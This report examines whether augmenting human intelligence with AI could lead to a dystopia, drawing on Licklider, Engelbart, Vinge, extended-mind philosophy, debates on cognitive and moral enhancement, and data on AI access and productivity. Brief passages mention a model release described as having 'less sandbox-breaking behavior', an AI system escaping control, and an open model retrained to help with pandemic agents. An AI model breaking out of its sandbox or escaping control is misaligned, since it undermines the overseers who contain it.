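# Could augmenting human intelligence with AI lead to a dystopia?

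## What augmentation means and what would make its outcome dystopian

Intelligence augmentation is the use of technology to raise what a person can work out or decide, with the person still taking part. Pen and paper augment anyone who does long multiplication, but since the 1960s the term has mostly referred to computers. It now covers a student who asks a chatbot to explain a proof, a lawyer whose AI assistant drafts alongside her all day, and proposals for implants that would link a healthy brain to a machine. Advocates expect people to understand more and decide better. Critics fear that a society could get much better at solving problems while most of its members lost their say in how to run it, their ability to judge for themselves, or the things they used to care about. This report calls that outcome a dystopia, and it could happen even if the advocates are also right.

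### From Licklider to Vinge

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960), a psychologist, described how he tracked what he did in the hours he regarded as working time during the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. In one case, several hours of calculation preceded a few seconds of understanding. He was also somewhat embarrassed to find that his choice of problems depended heavily on whether the clerical work was feasible. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested a partnership in which the computer does the routine work while the person sets the goals, frames the hypotheses and judges the results.

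Licklider took the word symbiosis from biology. His example was the fig tree, which cannot reproduce without the insect that pollinates it, while the insect cannot eat without the tree. Mutual dependence was therefore part of the idea from the start. He expected the partnership to be temporary, lasting perhaps 10, 15 or 500 years, and conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

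*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines augmenting someone's intellect as increasing their capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as their needs require, and find solutions. Later writers built on this definition. In Engelbart's example, an architect makes every design decision while working at a large screen with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect tries out a building on a hillside, moves it five feet, asks for catalogue data, and learns from the clerk that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

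Engelbart, an engineer, wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person working with artifacts, language (the concepts into which a person divides the world) and methods, rather than the computer alone. Training is one of his four means of augmentation, which implies that a better machine may be no gain at all if its user is less capable. He proposed pursuing the quickest gains first, then using the added effectiveness to achieve the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programming, since better programmers could build better tools for programmers.

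In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed several ways this could happen: AI, which most people had in mind; computer networks that "wake up" together with their users; interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent; and biological improvements to the brain. He called the network and interface work intelligence amplification, and thought it very likely a much easier route than AI because it could build on a human mind that already works.

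Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but by the end of the essay he had given up that hope. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has left humans inclined to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one. He gave no evidence for this worry. Still, it is a reason not to assume that keeping a human at the centre of a very capable system makes the system safe.

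### Three degrees of coupling

"AI augmentation" can mean quite different things depending on how closely a person's thinking depends on the device from minute to minute.

The loosest form of augmentation is a tool that someone consults now and then. For example, a cook asks a chatbot to convert a recipe from four servings to eleven. She decides what to ask and can see whether the answer looks wrong. If the chatbot disappeared, she would do the arithmetic by hand.

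A person is more closely coupled to an AI assistant they use throughout their work. For example, an office manager might have an AI system that summarises her mail, drafts her replies and keeps her calendar. It also works as an agent, carrying out a series of steps by itself, such as comparing flights and booking one. She still makes decisions, but she bases them on summaries she did not write, about messages she may not have opened, and losing the system would disrupt her whole week.

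The closest coupling is a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or does both. *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation* (Carter, 2020) gives a medical example from October 2019, when a Frenchman known as Thibault walked in a robotic suit that he controlled through implants on his brain. He had not walked in the two years since a fall. The device restored a lost ability, whereas augmentation proper would take a healthy person beyond the normal range. To illustrate augmentation, Carter, a philosopher, asks the reader to imagine checking the weather by thinking the question and having the answer arrive in their mind, without a screen or a voice. No such product existed when he wrote.

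### The borders with automation and biology

Automation means a machine does a task without the person taking part. It differs clearly from augmentation in theory, but in practice people can easily lose track of which one is happening.

Licklider had already seen the problem in the control systems of the 1950s. In older machinery, he wrote, the operator supplied the initiative, the direction, the integration and the criterion of success. In some of the new computer-centred systems, the operators mainly did whatever the engineers had found infeasible to automate, and were "there more to help than to be helped". He suggested the name "humanly extended machines" for these systems and did not consider them symbiotic. Whether a system augments people therefore depends on who supplies the direction and the criterion of success, not just on whether a human is involved.

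It can be hard to tell whether the person or the computer made a decision. Licklider described a case in which both turn up relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests a course of action that matches the person's hunch. Augmentation can also become automation without any change in the software. Suppose the office manager rewrites most of her assistant's drafts on Monday and approves forty of them unread on Friday. She has moved from one to the other, perhaps without noticing. A single system can also augment one person while automating another's job. Engelbart's computerised clerk augments the architect and automates the job of any human clerk who used to look things up for him. Vinge similarly observed that the mathematical and design software of his day freed its users from drudgery, which also meant that the truly productive work was left to a smaller and smaller elite.

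AI augmentation is easier to distinguish from biological enhancement, which raises intelligence by changing the body, for example through genes or drugs. No supplier can switch off or update an altered gene, so the change is harder to reverse than AI augmentation and harder for outsiders to tamper with.

In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) also distinguishes linking a brain to a machine from adding brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura assumes that any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid must take place in the person's own brain. Let $\Phi_H$ be the capacity of the unaided brain, and let $g$ be an increasing function that converts brain capacity and the flow of information between brain and machine into a capacity to consent. The flow cannot exceed what the brain can handle,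 so the capacity to consent can never exceed $g(\Phi_H, \Phi_H)$, however powerful the machine. Extra tissue would raise that limit, but with a growing risk to the person's sense of being the same person. The paper presents no data, and its argument depends almost entirely on the initial assumption, which a well-known school of philosophers rejects.

### Can a device be part of a mind?

The extended mind thesis holds that a person's thinking can take place partly outside the body. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with someone who has to judge whether a shape on a screen will fit a socket. She might rotate the shape in her head, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in some future, use a neural implant to rotate it. Most people would call the implant's work part of her thinking. The button does the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it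 sits outside her skull. Tetris players take about 300 milliseconds to rotate a piece with a button, including the time to select the button, compared with about 1,000 milliseconds in their heads, and they often rotate pieces to find out whether they fit.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to belief. Inga wants to visit a museum, recalls that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. A twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards but with 51st Street in his notebook, would walk to 51st Street. On this view, the twin has a different belief because his notebook is different, so anyone who changes Otto's notebook changes what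 he believes.

Four features make the notebook a good candidate. Otto rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get at the information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously accepted each entry at some point in the past. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the past acceptance is strictly necessary. They thought the Internet would probably fail the test, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many more people fit that description now than in 1998. An AI assistant that someone uses all day can have the first three features, but it often lacks the fourth because it composes new answers that the user has never considered.

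The requirement of automatic endorsement is also awkward because the more readily a person accepts a device's output, the stronger the case for calling the device part of their mind, and the less they check that output.

Philosophers still dispute the thesis. Critics say it confuses being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. In their view, the notebook helps Otto remember, but the remembering happens in Otto. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* defends the thesis against that charge. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* accepts that minds can extend but questions whether a human must always be at the core. It suggests that on the Internet, a machine's processing might extend to include people as its outlying parts. This idea is close to Licklider's humanly extended machine.

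The dispute matters less for the question of who controls the device than one might expect. Even if the notebook is only an aid, anyone who edits it can send Otto to the wrong street. But the thesis does raise the moral stakes, because Clark and Chalmers note that interfering with someone's surroundings could in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person.

Carter illustrates this with a new Otto, who asks for a memory implant, which its maker later updates. In one version, an update adds public holidays to his calendar without telling him. In another, after a consent notice too brief for him to understand, an update keeps inserting shopping tips and television suggestions, and he loses track of which plans are his own. A third update deletes entries that an algorithm classes as clutter, using criteria the company does not properly explain. In the fourth case, Otto gets a device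 that connects his stored information and proposes conclusions, which prevents insights he would otherwise have had. Carter counts all four as violations of freedom of thought because they add or remove attitudes while bypassing Otto's faculties.

The bank holiday example looks weak because Carter's definition also requires that the person cannot easily give up the implanted attitude, and nothing in the story suggests that Otto would find this one hard to give up. The other cases are more troubling, and all of them begin with a device that Otto chose. He consented to the device as it was when he got it, but the maker could keep changing it after he came to depend on it. Carter adds that this does not strictly require an implant, since in principle a smartphone would do.

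### Benign and dystopian outcomes

Vinge and the others describe what could go wrong but don't say what would make the overall result a dystopia. In this report, a dystopia is a lasting state in which most people have lost power, agency or their values, even though measured cognitive performance has risen. Each loss has to be tested for separately.

- Power: can people outside a small group still check those who hold control, and remove them?
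- Agency: can people form their own judgements, act on them and change course, including by giving up the device?
- Values: where people have come to care about different things, would they endorse the change on informed reflection?

A benign outcome is a lasting state in which performance has risen and most people pass all three tests. The definitions are deliberately lopsided, since failing one test is enough for a dystopia. Many outcomes fit neither definition, such as a bad decade that people recover from or serious harm to a minority.

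Performance rises in both outcomes, so we can't distinguish them by showing that people do better work with AI. A fall in unaided performance, meaning how well people do once they lose the tool, doesn't distinguish them either. Otto does badly without his notebook, and Clark and Chalmers would compare losing it to losing part of his brain. Dependence becomes a loss of agency when he can no longer tell whether the notebook is right, or can't refuse the next update.

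The agency test cannot require complete independence, because nobody has ever had it. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, treats autonomy as a scale from complete determination by outside forces to self-determination, and a person's position on it changes with their surroundings. He also argues that users of systems built to hold their attention cannot reliably tell assistance from steering. If he is right, asking people whether they feel in control will not show whether they are. The values test has a similar weakness, because people may use the system that changed them to do their informed reflecting.

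Augmentation could lead to the bad outcome in three ways. It could concentrate power, if a small group gets the strongest version first or controls the devices that everyone else thinks with. It could weaken human judgement, if people hand over so much of their thinking that they can no longer check what they approve. On a large scale, this would contribute to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over people's work. Augmentation could also cause value drift, if advice or direct links to the brain lead people to care about things they would reject on informed reflection.

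Any of these can cause the others. People who have lost the habit of checking are easier to steer, and a company with no serious rivals has less reason to tell them what its updates do. Once their values have shifted, they may no longer mind being steered. Engelbart's advice to use each gain to achieve the next would work just as well for a group that wanted to stay ahead of everyone else. This can also happen without bad intentions. In Carter's story, the maker accidentally blocks Otto's insights with a product meant to help him organise his mind.

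## Whether more intelligent people would make the world safer

The best reason to run those risks is that humanity already faces problems it doesn't know how to solve, some of which could kill most people. If better thinking would help with pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI itself, leaving human ability unchanged is also risky. Most of the literature on this question is about biological enhancement, which philosophers usually call "cognitive enhancement", so some of its arguments don't apply well to AI tools.

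### The reversal test

Many people think a general rise in intelligence would do more harm than good, because they expect cleverer people to be more competitive, more easily bored or better at inventing weapons. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that many of these judgements come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. One study they cite surveyed Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Most customers in both groups preferred the service they already had (60.2 per cent of those with the reliable supply and 58.3 per cent of those with the unreliable one). Only 5.7 per cent of those with the reliable supply wanted the cheaper, less reliable service, and 5.8 per cent of the other group wanted to pay for the better one.

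The test applies to someone who objects that raising a quantity, here average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord ask whether that person thinks lowering it would be good. Hardly anyone will say yes, and an objector who says no is committed to the view that the present level is a local optimum, where a small move in either direction would make society worse off. Few points on a typical curve are local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if today's level were one. The objector now has to explain the coincidence, and if they can't, Bostrom and Ord take this as a reason to suspect status quo bias.

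This only shifts the burden of proof, and sometimes an objector can meet it. Bostrom and Ord imagine making everyone four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people of the present height, and a change in height has no obvious benefit that would justify the cost of altering them, so someone can reasonably oppose making people either taller or shorter.

Bostrom and Ord think the available explanations fail to show that the current level of human intelligence is the best one. Evolution may have optimized the ratio of heart size to body size, but it shaped human brains for a life without reading or arithmetic, when food was scarce, and it selects for having descendants rather than for living well. Schools would have to rewrite their curricula for cleverer children, but they would only have to do so once, and the benefits would last. An objector might also say that morality concerns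 only people who exist or will exist anyway, so nobody has a duty to create cleverer ones. Bostrom and Ord reply that no existing person would eat lead paint to become slightly less intelligent, so existing people have their own reasons to want to be more intelligent.

Bostrom and Ord's answer to the argument from risk is less convincing. They point out that unforeseen consequences can be good as well as bad, and that a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music. That is true, but people cannot enjoy unexpected benefits if an unexpected harm kills them first. Bostrom and Ord also say that greater intelligence would help people deal with pandemics and with dangers nobody has noticed yet. The argument then depends on whether intelligence raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, which the reversal test cannot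 show.

### The same asymmetry, with two conclusions

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, published in November 2025, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on ways to make people more intelligent, argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would lower existential risk (X-risk), the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He writes mostly about biological methods and has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, most likely through choosing or editing the genes of future children. He also assumes that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, would kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment first. Readers who think the danger is smaller can still use most of his reasoning.

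He mainly argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad outcomes do. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but helping the patient requires knowing where to cut, what to do next and how to care for them afterwards. A pile of nuclear material that melts down is much easier to make than one that heats up steadily and yields usable energy.

Some problems also allow only one attempt. If the first very powerful AI system goes badly wrong, its makers may not get to build a second. Nobody can run the United States government several times for a century and pick the best version. Trial and error doesn't work in such cases, so people have to rely on theory and foresight. Someone who wants a big effect and doesn't mind a bad one can usually fail and try again. Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra thinking ability would help people who want good outcomes more than it would help people who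 want bad ones or are careless about them.

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, also hold that harming is easier than helping, but this makes them more worried about cleverer people. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly every card in place to stand and falls when someone removes one. Most drivers could kill several people any day by driving into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization needed a ten-year worldwide campaign to end it. They argue that deliberately releasing a modified virus could kill as many people in far less time.

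In the mid-20th century, a few states acquired the means to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that millions of people could have such means this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Among that many people, a few will want to use them. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, and faster science is therefore "in one respect" a change for the worse.

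Even if a catastrophe is easier to cause than to prevent, whether more ability is good also depends on how much ability people already have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that causing a certain catastrophe takes an ability of 100 and preventing it takes 130. If people are at 110, they can already cause it, and further gains only bring them closer to being able to prevent it. If they are at 95, a gain of 10 points makes them able to cause it but still far from able to prevent it. Benson-Tilsen's argument works best in the first situation, and Persson and Savulescu's in the second.

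States with nuclear arsenals have been able to cause catastrophic harm for decades, and small groups may eventually be able to as well. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a few people with a typical education do catastrophic damage. He thinks nobody knows one today, but that science will probably discover one. He also notes that some people hope intelligence augmentation and brain-computer interfaces will protect humanity from superintelligence. He writes that these might help against a system that had escaped control, but could also create new opportunities for misuse and so have the opposite effect.

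### Whether moral enhancement should come first

Persson and Savulescu propose moral enhancement, which means improving people's motives and moral dispositions, such as altruism and the sense of justice. They doubt that education can do enough in time, so they want research into drugs and genetic changes as well. They admit that no method strong enough exists or is likely to exist soon.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) denied Persson and Savulescu's claim that harming is easier than helping. In an earlier paper, they had cited a gunman who killed 32 people within minutes and claimed that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives as quickly. Harris gave the counterexample of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people. He added that children in a queue can swallow 32 doses of polio vaccine in about the time the shooting took.

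Persson and Savulescu answered that Schuringa could save the plane only because someone else was trying to blow it up, whereas the driver doesn't need anyone else to act first. They seem right about how often the opportunities arise. The vaccine example is harder for them to answer, because it shows that people can make helping easy by doing the research and setting up clinics. Persson and Savulescu accept a similar point about charities, through which an ordinary donor in a rich country could save hundreds of lives. How easy it is to help therefore depends partly on what people have already invented and built, and better thinking would presumably speed up that work.

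Harris's main objection was that if people hold back cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement works, some of them will die every day of causes that faster science might have prevented. Waiting might also achieve little, because moral enhancement does nothing about asteroids or new diseases and would not stop a well-meaning but incompetent person from causing a disaster. Harris also thought that clearer thinking and education were the most reliable moral enhancement available. In his example, racism usually rests on false beliefs about other groups, which evidence can correct in a way that it may not correct a fear of spiders.

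Persson and Savulescu deny that they asked for a pause in cognitive enhancement. They want both cognitive and moral enhancement, partly because finding a moral enhancement in time may require faster science. Fenton had already raised that point against them in *The perils of failing to enhance*. Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, still think Harris read Persson and Savulescu fairly. If cognitive enhancement is unacceptably risky without moral enhancement, and moral enhancement is a long way off, then a long delay to cognitive enhancement seems to follow, which would delay moral enhancement too.

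Gordon and Ragonese propose a solution in two stages. First, regulators would allow new cognitive enhancements only for researchers trying to develop safe moral enhancement, after psychological profiling to screen out the very few who might want mass destruction. If the research succeeds, anyone could choose to have the moral enhancement, and those who did could then choose to have the cognitive enhancement as well.

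They concede that a bad researcher might slip through or that the enhancement might leak to the public, but reply that a small, screened group is much less likely than the whole population to contain someone bent on destruction, and that doing nothing is also dangerous. The plan relies heavily on the profiling, though. If the profiling worked reliably, regulators could use it to decide who gets cognitive enhancement at all, and the moral enhancement would matter less. If it didn't, the first stage would be unsafe. The plan also assumes that researchers can separate the two kinds of enhancement well enough to give them one at a time. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) disputes this, arguing that improving someone's thinking already involves aiming at certain moral goods.

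The proposal would be even harder to apply to AI tools, because ordinary people already have them. At most, a government could apply the first stage to stronger, unreleased versions. AI is easier to handle in one respect, because the supplier can try to make a tool refuse dangerous requests while still helping with everything else. A pill that improves someone's memory also improves their memory for dangerous things. Such refusals do not require anyone to become a better person, but they give the supplier a say in what people can think about with the tool's help.

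### What would speed up, and what would not

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen also lists ways his own field could make things worse. He was looking for anything that might change his mind, and he warns that he doesn't believe many of the items. He assumes everyone would have access to the enhancement, which sets aside most worries about who gets it first.

He asks which activities greater intelligence would speed up. It helps most where difficult ideas are scarce, and less where money, time or goodwill is scarce. Theoretical AI research is short of ideas, so it would gain a lot. It is also hard to regulate, because people can do it by talking to each other and using ordinary computers. Research that relies on huge training runs would gain less directly, but its money and status would attract many of the new geniuses.

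Greater intelligence would speed up regulation less than research, because most of the work of regulating doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. Someone has to explain the danger to many people, who then need time to understand it, argue about it and negotiate. Values may change even more slowly. Past some point, researchers might move too fast for regulators to keep up with them, as tax evaders and media pirates often do.

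Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, shows how large the difference could be. It gives the overall speed-up of a job when only part of the job gets faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose that augmentation makes thinking 4 times faster, and that thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time in some branch of AI research but only 30 per cent of the time it takes to agree a regulation. These shares are assumed for the example. The research then becomes $1/(0.1+0.225)$, or about 3.1, times faster, and agreeing the regulation becomes $1/(0.7+0.075)$, or about 1.3, times faster. Even if thinking took no time at all, agreeing the regulation would be only about 1.4 times faster.

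This can change which comes first. Suppose a dangerous technique was ten years away and the rules to contain it were five years away. After the speed-up, the technique arrives in about 3.3 years and the rules in about 3.9, so the rules are late even though everyone is working faster.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shares. Nielsen mentions the objection that factors other than intelligence hold science back, including the need to learn some facts by observing the world, sometimes over long periods. Much AI research also has to wait for chips and experiments. If thinking took up only half of the research time, the research would go 1.6 times as fast, the technique would arrive after 6.25 years, and the rules would still be ready first. Benson-Tilsen's reasoning is therefore sound, but nobody can say how serious the worry is without knowing what slows each activity.

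Alignment research badly needs ideas, but Benson-Tilsen lists several reasons why more intelligent people could help it less than they help research that makes AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can try many things in parallel, quickly see what works and combine the results. In alignment, he says, the most important problems mostly appear only in systems that nobody has built yet, and a good result is often a new constraint that everyone else then has to learn. The work also takes patience, humility and skill at finding flaws in one's own ideas, none of which necessarily rises with IQ. Even speeding up both fields equally wouldn't be enough, because if capabilities research was going to win the race, it would just win sooner.

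Other items on the list concern the enhanced people. Those who choose enhancement early might be unusually reckless, or might form a close-knit group with shared blind spots. Existing ways of teaching values and catching mistakes might not work on them.

### Which arguments carry over to AI tools

The argument about uneven speed-ups readily applies to AI too, because it depends on the kind of work, not on genes. It is also more pressing for AI, since a child with edited genes needs some twenty years to grow up, while an AI tool can help a researcher the day it comes out. But the argument is weaker for regulators. Benson-Tilsen expects them to get little help partly because most people already alive wouldn't get much enhancement, whereas a serving minister can now use an AI tool to summarise the evidence and draft a bill. This reduces the preparatory work, though it can't make opponents agree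 any sooner.

Some of his arguments for enhancement apply much less well to AI tools. He suggests that millions of human geniuses would cure diseases and create such abundance that people would have less reason to gamble on building superhuman AI. AI tools could create abundance too, but developing them requires AI research, and the income from them pays for more of it. He also hopes that cleverer AI researchers would understand the danger of what they were building and stop, but a tool that writes their code may let them build a system sooner without understanding it any better.

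His worries about how parents and other children would treat enhanced children have no close counterpart in AI tools. Questions about who gets the strongest tools and whether their users would keep their values do apply to AI, but they don't depend on whether more intelligence is good in general.

### Intelligence and judgement

Even if the speed-ups were equal, people might become more capable without becoming wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control.

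He concedes that, in practice, the people working on enhancement would aim at IQ because it is fairly easy to measure. One commenter pointed out that wisdom has no equivalent test. Makers of AI tools face a similar temptation, because it is much easier to check whether a tool helped someone write a working program than whether it improved a decision whose effects will take ten years to appear.

Benson-Tilsen grants that this worry may be partly valid, but he replies that judgement and wisdom are also difficult thinking tasks. Even someone's values depend on what they understand about the world, and working out how to improve public debate is another hard problem that needs clever people. He also sometimes doubts the sincerity of people who claim that enhancement would increase existential risk, since few of them seem to spend time finding out why society uses cleverness for bad ends. That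 is a little unfair, because people can notice a danger without being experts on it.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, pressed the objection in the comments. Assuming that he had an IQ of 145, he estimated that about 11 million people were more intelligent than he was. Almost none of them were trying to do anything about existential risk from AI; the mathematician Terence Tao, for example, was not. Ten years earlier, the reason might have been that they had never thought about AI, but that is no longer a plausible explanation. Dai concluded that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, seems to rise surprisingly little with intelligence. If so, enhancement would do little to relieve the shortage of strategic competence, which is humanity's worst, and might create more and harder strategic problems.

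Other commenters disputed the figure of 11 million, and recalculations in the thread ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million, but the difference matters little to the argument. A bigger problem is that Dai doesn't compare these people with everyone else. "Almost none" of several million could still be a much larger proportion than among people of average intelligence. Some of them may also have considered the risk and judged it small, or decided they could do more good elsewhere, and they would count as incompetent only if Dai is right about the danger. Still, his comment gives some reason to doubt that clever people will automatically notice what matters.

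Benson-Tilsen said he was still thinking through the question but expected to keep placing a high value on enhancement. He also thought the objection made it more valuable to influence other traits, for example through good parenting, and to improve the intellectual culture in which enhanced children would grow up. This gives up part of the original case, since more intelligence is no longer enough on its own to make the world safer.

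### A society adapted to its present abilities

Benson-Tilsen's list also contains a direct reply to the reversal test. Institutions, including any that now keep dangerous technologies under control, developed around people of roughly the present ability. A fast change in ability could create conditions in which those institutions no longer work. For example, officials may have twelve weeks to read the responses to a public consultation, which is enough time if people write at human speed. If everyone can produce fifty well-argued pages in an afternoon, the consultation may fail because officials can't read all the responses in time, even though each one is better than before.

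This would explain the coincidence that Bostrom and Ord find suspicious. Today's level of ability may be a local optimum because people have fitted so much else to it, including their institutions. An opponent of enhancement can then be right that society does best at today's level of ability if its institutions stay the same, and an advocate can also be right that society would do better with higher ability and institutions to match. The reversal test still counts against the view that present ability is ideal whatever the institutions, but it doesn't show that society can move safely to higher ability and new institutions.

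Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, partly to deal with transition costs. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, but a safe gene therapy can raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to cancel it out. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and because the therapy is permanent, everyone will slowly become more intelligent than before. It would be absurd to add more of the chemical to the water to prevent this. But if that rise is welcome despite the adjustments it requires, a similar rise should be welcome now, even though there has been no contamination.

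This is a good answer to someone who opposes any increase because adjusting to it would be a nuisance. However, the damage in the story is mild, people recover gradually, and everyone recovers together, so it mainly supports an increase that is small, slow and shared, and augmentation with AI might be none of these. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Clarke (2016), another philosopher, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise.

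Their cost-benefit comparison also assumes that the transition ends well. They can weigh a one-off disruption, such as a new school curriculum or a rewritten tax code, against a permanent gain, but that reasoning fails if somebody causes an irreversible disaster during the years when rules lag behind research.

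## How augmentation could concentrate power

Even if greater ability would make humanity safer overall, it matters who gets it and when. Power is concentrated when a small group gains lasting control over others who can no longer check it. A landlord whose lawyer has a better AI assistant than the tenant's lawyer has an unfair advantage, but this is ordinary inequality because voters can still change the law. Augmentation could make such advantages permanent in four ways. Some people could get much better tools than everyone else, an early lead could pay for a bigger one, the companies that supply the tools could control the people who depend on them, and rulers could stop needing other people's cooperation.

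### Who gets the best tools

Many people have some access to AI. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that the chatbot had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. Most used it for free, and use was growing especially fast in low- and middle-income countries.

*Global AI Adoption in 2025*, a January 2026 report from Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, found that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the Global South. The gap had widened by 0.8 percentage points in six months, but the ratio between the two figures had barely changed, so whether access is becoming less equal depends partly on how one measures it.

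Free users don't get the strongest models. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one new model as two products, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and that organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anyone who pays can use Fable, but the free plan includes neither Fable nor Opus, the next model down, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026).

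Among paying customers, those with more money can also run more AI agents for longer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic engineer who had Fable write an operating system from scratch. Fable kept at it day and night for eight days, dividing the work among more than a thousand subagents. A student with a subscription can use the same model, but she can't afford to keep a thousand agents running for a week.

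The strongest cybersecurity tools are even harder to get. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and exploits security flaws. At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for advanced security work, could use it, but the company planned to give every approved Daybreak Red customer access within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

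Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives some idea of how much the restricted models add. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos rediscovered 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, rediscovered 81.3 per cent. Opus therefore missed about 340 flaws and Mythos about 190, a difference that matters because an attacker may need only one flaw that the defender missed. The restriction is also looser than it sounds, because business customers outside the application scheme can use Mythos through Anthropic's code-scanning product.

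Access to AI has also depended on location. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the group with access to an earlier version, Mythos 5, at first had no Indian members. Nasscom, India's software industry association, reportedly objected that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. In June 2026 Anthropic extended access to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including India.

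People outside these programmes can download an open-weight model, whose maker publishes the parameters learned in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put these models only a few months behind the best closed ones in May 2026. This makes it hard for any company to keep an ability to itself for long, but it also helps attackers. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes how the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers complain that limits on OpenAI's defensive tier now leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

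### Whether AI tools narrow the gaps between users

Even with equal access, AI tools would widen the gaps between people if those already ahead gained more from them. Results from recent studies conflict on whether those people gain more.

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and experienced ones for 27 per cent. AI raised output by an estimated 3.6 per cent overall, but only experienced programmers gained measurably.

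Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, found the opposite pattern, with less experienced developers gaining more. They combined three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave randomly chosen developers an AI coding assistant. Among 4,867 developers, those who used it completed about 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Random assignment makes this the better evidence about cause and effect. But these developers worked inside companies, where colleagues could set suitable tasks and catch bad code, and beginners on GitHub often lack that help.

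*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. AI also helped employees who rarely developed products catch up with those who did so regularly.

An earlier study found the same split. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, first circulated in 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents gained most, while the best became slightly faster and their quality fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six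 months' experience who did not.

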